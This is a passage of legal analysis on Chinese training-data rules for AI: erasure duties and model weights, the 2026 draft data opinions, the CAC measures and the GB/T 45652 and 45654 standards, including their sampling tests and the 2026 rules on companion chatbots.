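On the narrow reading, the duty to delete personal information covers stored files but not model weights, because weights contain no record of the user that anyone could look up and erase. IAPP's *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant* reports that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark take this view of European law. They hold that language models contain no personal data, so people's rights over their data cannot extend to the model, and that unlawful training does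 not make later use of the model unlawful. Companies have a practical reason to agree, since retraining a large model for each closed account would be extremely expensive. Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* reports that privacy teams usually delete the source data everywhere and exclude the person from future training, but leave existing models unchanged. Kota works at Microsoft, so this is good evidence of industry practice but weaker evidence of what the law requires.

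The broad reading is based on models' ability to memorize data. The Personal Information Protection Law defines personal information as information about an identifiable person recorded "electronically or by other means", regardless of format. If the chatbot gives out the user's address when someone asks for it, the model has in some sense recorded the address, and the developer still has that copy after deleting the other one.

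Applied literally, Article 24 would, on this reading, require a developer to switch off its chatbot when one user closes an account. The developer would say that it cannot remove one person's data from a trained model, so the exception for technical difficulty would apply. But that exception permits only storage and protection, so the developer could keep the weights but not run the model. It is hard to believe that the State Council intended this result, which counts against adopting the broad reading without qualification.

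*没有删除,只能遗忘* ("No deletion, only forgetting"), a 2024 Chinese law article, accepts that deleting information from a large model is costly and imprecise, and that the information is hard to locate. It therefore interprets the "necessary security protection measures" in Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which has the same exception as Article 24 of the Regulations, according to their purpose. A measure would count if it had the same effect as deletion, and the company would be liable unless it could show that it was not at fault. A filter that reliably stops the chatbot from revealing the address might pass this test, but one that fails when a user rephrases the question would not.

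Improvements in machine unlearning could also make it harder for a developer to call deletion technically difficult. Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model, and *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes it as an emerging tool for complying with privacy law.

In the United States, regulators and private plaintiffs increasingly seek orders to delete both wrongfully obtained data and the models built with them. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) acknowledges that these orders have value as a deterrent but finds a serious flaw in the remedy. Proportion is one concern, since a company could lose a model trained on billions of good records because of a few thousand bad ones. Under China's Regulations, the authorities can order corrections, suspend a service or confiscate illegal income, but no article mentions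 destroying a model.

The narrow reading fits the wording of the Regulations better for most people in a corpus, because no one can extract their details from the model. It is much less convincing once someone shows that the model repeats a particular person's information. The developer is then disclosing that information to anyone who asks, and disclosure is a form of handling under Article 62 wherever the information is stored. The easiest protection is to anonymize the chat logs before training, so that the model contains no personal information from them that would need to be deleted.

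### The National Data Administration's draft opinions

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency responsible for developing China's data economy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI, *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见*. The public can comment until 6 December. The agency had released a national plan for AI data in June. *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (MLex, 2026) reports that the plan included putting rules on data rights into practice.

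The draft would confirm that companies may train on data they have lawfully obtained. It uses China's division of data rights into rights to hold, use and trade data. A company with the right to use data could train on them, and one with the right to trade data could supply them to others for training. Both would have to respect the law, their contracts and other people's rights. If a contract does not specify a use, the buyer could train on the data under similar conditions.

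That default would help the developer much more with a licensed collection of novels than with the customer-service transcripts, because Article 12 of the Regulations already requires a contract for personal information to state the purpose. A contract that left out the purpose would be defective before the default could apply.

Under the draft's ninth point, a company that has developed a model and later discovers a compliance problem with the data could still enjoy "relevant rights and interests" in the model, provided that it bears its legal liability and does not violate the law. If the vendor turned out to have sold the transcripts without the callers' consent, the developer might have to pay a fine and delete the files, but it would not automatically lose its claim to the model. This would weaken the argument that unlawful training data taint everything made from them.

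The protection covers problems that come to light "afterwards", which suggests that a developer that knew about them from the start could not rely on it. The draft also does not define the rights that a company would keep, and a company could own a model without being allowed to run it. The condition about not violating the law does not settle the deletion question. If the Personal Information Protection Law requires a developer to stop a model from revealing someone's address, the ninth point would not excuse the developer from doing so.

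Under the same point, the authorities would encourage companies to buy registered data. They would also explore treating a registration certificate as evidence that the buyer took reasonable care, which could reduce the buyer's civil or administrative liability. The agency's April draft on these certificates proposed no new enforcement right, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026). The November draft would therefore give the certificates a legal use they have lacked so far.

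The draft repeatedly refers to "lawfully" collected data but has no rule on when scraping a public website is lawful. Its twelfth point requires all the activities it covers to comply with the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other existing rules, and to protect privacy, trade secrets and copyright.

Even the final opinions would be a policy document, which ranks below the Regulations and cannot change them. But they could influence how officials use their discretion, for example when deciding whether a buyer was careless. A search up to 5 December found news reports, such as Xinhua's summary of the draft's twelve measures, but no published response from developers, rights holders or lawyers.

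## How the CAC's generative AI measures and national standards fill in the duty

Article 19 of the Regulations requires "effective measures" but does not name any. The Hangzhou developer has to look for them in the Interim Measures, which are binding but general, and in two recommended national standards, which give percentages and sample sizes but are not binding by themselves.

### Training data in the Interim Measures

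Article 7 of the Interim Measures covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. A provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and make them more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 19 of the Regulations uses the same phrase for measures to deal with security risks.

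The last item in Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to follow other laws and administrative regulations, and the "relevant regulatory requirements" of the authorities. A provider that breaches Article 19 of the Regulations therefore also breaches Article 7. The reference to regulatory requirements also lets the CAC insist on a standard that would otherwise be voluntary.

Article 8 covers labelling, in which people or software add tags, ratings or model answers to examples. The provider must write clear and workable labelling rules, train and supervise the labellers, and check a sample of their work. Under the national standard GB/T 45654, labellers must also pass a test before they start, and nobody may review their own labels. It also requires the provider to discard a whole batch of ordinary labels if a spot check finds illegal and harmful information. For labels that teach a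 model to respond safely, a reviewer must approve every item.

Article 17 of the Measures applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Under Article 19 of the Measures (not Article 19 of the Regulations), a provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms when inspectors ask, and must give them technical help and data. A provider that kept no record of its sources could not comply, even if every source was lawful.

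### From a technical document to two national standards

SAC/TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set the first detailed test for training data in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The committee published it on 29 February 2024 as a technical document without the status of a national standard. The document already contained the 5% limit for sources and the sampling test that providers use today.

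Two recommended national standards followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45654 sets basic security requirements for the whole service, and GB/T 45652 covers training data in more detail. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft GB/T 45654. Companies therefore had a say in the tests they would have to pass, so the thresholds are probably achievable.

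GB/T 45654 is based on TC260-003 but leaves out some of its rules on training data, including a ban on using any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. Without that ban, a developer could train on harmless pages from a blocked foreign site, although the other rules on content and lawful sources still apply.

The 2025 standards also dropped two recommendations that benefited rights holders. TC260-003 recommended that providers publish a summary of the parts of their training data that involve intellectual property, and that they answer outsiders' questions about which works they had used. Both 2025 standards require a complaints channel, but neither gives rights holders a right to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

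### What a developer has to do

GB/T 45652 follows the data from collection to training. The main steps are these, with some details from GB/T 45654:

1. **Reject bad sources.** The developer samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal and harmful information. A source can be a domain name, a supplier or an open-source dataset.
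2. **Record where the data came from.** For a web page, this means its address. For a supplier's dataset, it means the name, the organization and the contract or licence. For users' chats, it means the service, the user's identifier and proof of authorization.
3. **Use several sources for each type of data.** Images, code and text in one language are examples of types. Each source must supply at least 1% of its type.
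4. **Filter everything.** Before training, the developer removes illegal and harmful information from all the data, using methods such as keywords, classification models and manual checks, and records the results.
5. **Check for poisoned data.** The developer should look for items that an attacker has planted to make the model worse in general, or to trigger wrong answers to particular inputs, and repair or remove them.
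6. **Mix foreign and domestic data.** A training batch that contains foreign data must also contain a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data. The standard gives no figure. "Foreign" includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

The 1% rule is hard to apply to a web crawl. If every domain name is a separate source and must supply at least 1% of the Chinese text, the developer can use at most 100 websites. The assessment section suggests a more workable reading, because it requires 1% from each *kind* of source (每种数据来源). All crawled websites could then count as one kind, and suppliers and users as others. GB/T 45654 also requires several sources but sets no minimum share.

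Both standards forbid developers from collecting data that others have clearly marked as off limits. GB/T 45654 gives the example of a robots.txt file, in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. This ban partly restores a requirement in the 2021 draft of the Regulations that scrapers respect industry conventions.

The standards also cover what a buyer must find out about purchased data, which Article 12 of the Regulations leaves open. Under GB/T 45654, the developer may use the vendor's customer-service transcripts only if the vendor gives commitments about their source, quality and security, with supporting evidence. The developer must then review that evidence.

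The record-keeping rule conflicts with anonymization, the safest way to treat chat logs. GB/T 45652 requires the developer to attach a user identifier to each chat sample, so the samples are not anonymous. The standard recommends replacing identifying details and storing the key separately. This protects users if someone steals the training files, but the developer can still work out who wrote each message.

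GB/T 45654 requires developers to let users turn off training on their chats. If the control is a menu option, turning it off must take no more than four clicks from the main screen. A setting that is on by default could meet this requirement, but it would not prove that the user had consented. The standard separately requires a record of each user's authorization.

CSET's English translation of GB/T 45654 makes the rule on personal information look stricter than it is. In the translation, a developer must obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances set by law. The original Chinese uses "or" (或者), so a developer can rely on another legal basis, such as the rule on lawfully public information, without getting consent from everyone named on a web page.

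### The sampling test on 10 million items

GB/T 45652 also has a final test of the whole corpus. Suppose that the developer has 10 million items, all of them text:

| Method | Minimum sample | Share that must be clean | Clean items needed | Bad items allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check the items | 4,000 | 96% | 3,840 | 160 |
| Software checks the items | 10% of the corpus, here 1 million | 98% | 980,000 | 20,000 |

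The corpus must pass both checks. Under GB/T 45654, the developer repeats them for each type of data. If 4 million of the items were images, people would check 4,000 texts and 4,000 images, and software would check 600,000 texts and 400,000 images.

The manual sample can stay at 4,000 even for a corpus of 10 billion items, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size. A corpus with 3% bad items would almost always pass the manual check, and one with 5% would almost always fail. But a corpus of 10 million items just below the 4% limit could contain nearly 400,000 bad ones, which fits poorly with the instruction to filter out all illegal and harmful information. The most likely explanation is that the filtering rule is a goal, and the test sets how many mistakes an assessor will accept.

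The software check has a higher pass mark but may be easier to pass, because neither standard requires the developer to use different tools for filtering and testing. A developer that tests the corpus with the same keywords and classification model it used for filtering will find very little, since those tools have already removed what they can detect. The manual check is therefore better evidence that the filter works.

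### Does "data security" include political content?

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", as CSET's translators point out. In rules on training data, it covers both data protection (preventing theft, tampering and leaks) and content control (keeping forbidden material out of the data so that the model is less likely to produce it).

The standards serve both aims. The public draft of GB/T 45652, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), from China's market regulator and standards administration, distinguished between the security of the data and the security of the AI service. The final version dropped that explanation but kept both kinds of rules, including requirements for backups and encrypted transfers and the 5% limit.

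The standards use "illegal and harmful information" mainly to mean 29 of the 31 security risks listed in GB/T 45654. Of the 29, eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the state's image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The remaining two risks on the list are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. CSET concluded that the draft of GB/T 45654 dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly about content the Communist Party objects to.

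The final GB/T 45652 also gives content control more weight in places. A company must filter its data to meet the standard, but the check for poisoned data is only recommended, so a company can skip it and still pass the assessment. Yet poisoning is a form of tampering, one of the risks that Article 19 of the Regulations most clearly covers. GB/T 45654 partly makes up for this by requiring regular checks of the trained model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

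The text of Article 19 supports reading it as a data protection rule much more than as a content control rule. Articles 5 and 31 of the Regulations list the same dangers to data as Article 9, such as tampering and leaks, and none of the three articles mentions forbidden opinions or damage to the state's image.

The text gives limited support for a broader reading. Article 3 bases data security work on the "overall national security concept", a Party doctrine that includes political security, but it states a principle for the whole field and does not define a risk. Article 9 requires handlers to prevent crimes that make use of network data. That duty could cover a dataset built to produce terrorist propaganda, but applying it to an ordinary web crawl in which 6% of the pages are vulgar or unflattering to the government would be a stretch. Part of Article 31 also leaves its list of risks open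 with the word "等" ("and so on").

The CAC's later rules on human-like AI services also support the narrow reading. Their article on training data covers socialist core values in one item and data security, including preventing leaks, in another. If "data security" already included political content, the CAC would not have needed separate items.

The better legal basis for content control is Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which bans services from generating forbidden content. Even this article controls training data only indirectly, because it applies to what the model produces. If a developer protects its corpus well but the corpus fails the 96% test, the CAC could object to the developer's filing but would have a weak case for a fine under Article 55 of the Regulations. The case would be stronger if an attacker had planted the forbidden material, because the developer would have failed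 to prevent tampering.

### How recommended standards come to bind

Articles 9 and 10 of the Regulations refer only to the mandatory requirements of national standards, and Article 19 does not mention standards. The pressure to follow GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45654 comes mainly from filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but does not explain how to do one; TC260-003 supplied the method. A provider that filed had to assess itself against the document's requirements and submit the report. If it did the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the people in charge of security and legal compliance had to sign it. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists supporting "filing management" among the standard's purposes, and the standard's scope includes use by the authorities and outside assessors.

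This is good evidence that the filing system was meant to use these tests. It is weaker evidence of how strictly officials apply them, since it includes no case in which they rejected a model because its training data scored 95%. TC260-003 also allowed a provider to miss a requirement if it explained and proved that a different measure achieved the same result. A provider that met only some of the requirements had to report that it "partially" met them, but the document did not make this a ground for refusal.

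Inspections also give companies a reason to follow GB/T 45652, because the records it requires include much of the information that inspectors can demand under Article 19 of the Interim Measures. A company that ignores the standard still has to produce this information another way.

CSET described TC260-003 in 2024 as a set of processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt", but it doubts that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are enforceable. A search found no published reply to CSET's doubt from the CAC or the standards committee.

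CSET's two views are consistent if the authorities have the most power at the filing stage. A company that must file before it launches a chatbot has a strong reason to pass the tests. Once the service is running, GB/T 45654 makes the company itself responsible for organizing a new assessment after each major update. A developer that releases a new model every few months could easily put less work into checking the later training sets, and outsiders would not see the difference. The filing requirement also does not cover services outside Article 17 of the Measures, such as a specialized tool with no influence on public opinion, although Article 19 of the Regulations may still apply to them.

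### The 2026 rules on human-like AI services

The CAC and four other bodies issued the final measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. Customer-service bots and work assistants are exempt if they do not offer it.

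Article 11, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, requires providers to strengthen the management of training data, which is close to the wording of Article 19 of the Regulations. It keeps the duties in the December 2025 draft to clean and label the data and to prevent poisoning and tampering, and it also sets these requirements:

- The data must come from lawful sources and conform to the law and to socialist core values.
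- The provider must make the data more transparent and reliable.
- It must make the data more diverse and use methods such as adversarial training, in which the model practises on inputs designed to make it fail.
- It must assess the security of synthetic data, meaning data that a computer has generated, before relying on them for training.
- It must inspect the data routinely and update them regularly.
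- It must protect the data against leaks and similar risks.

These measures are a departmental rule, so they make some of the standards' advice legally binding for providers of companion chatbots. Providers must now prevent data poisoning, whereas GB/T 45652 only recommends checking for it. Their training data must also conform to socialist core values, which Article 7 of the Interim Measures does not require.

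Article 16 forbids providers from training on sensitive personal information from users' chats without separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. This matters more for companion chatbots than for most services because users are likely to discuss their health and relationships with them.

Providers must also assess their handling of training data and report to the provincial CAC office when they launch a service, when new technology changes it significantly, or when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can inspect the provider on site. The authorities can therefore look at training data regularly after launch, when the filing system is weakest.

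Article 1 of the December 2025 draft named the Regulations among its legal bases. The final Article 1 names the three parent laws and the regulations on protecting minors online, and covers the rest with "and other laws and administrative regulations". Leaving out the Regulations makes little practical difference, because Article 30 requires the authorities to apply the penalties in laws and administrative regulations first. A companion service that fails to secure its training data can therefore be fined up to 1 million yuan under Article 55 of the Regulations. The measures' own fines apply only where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, and are capped at 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has been harmed.
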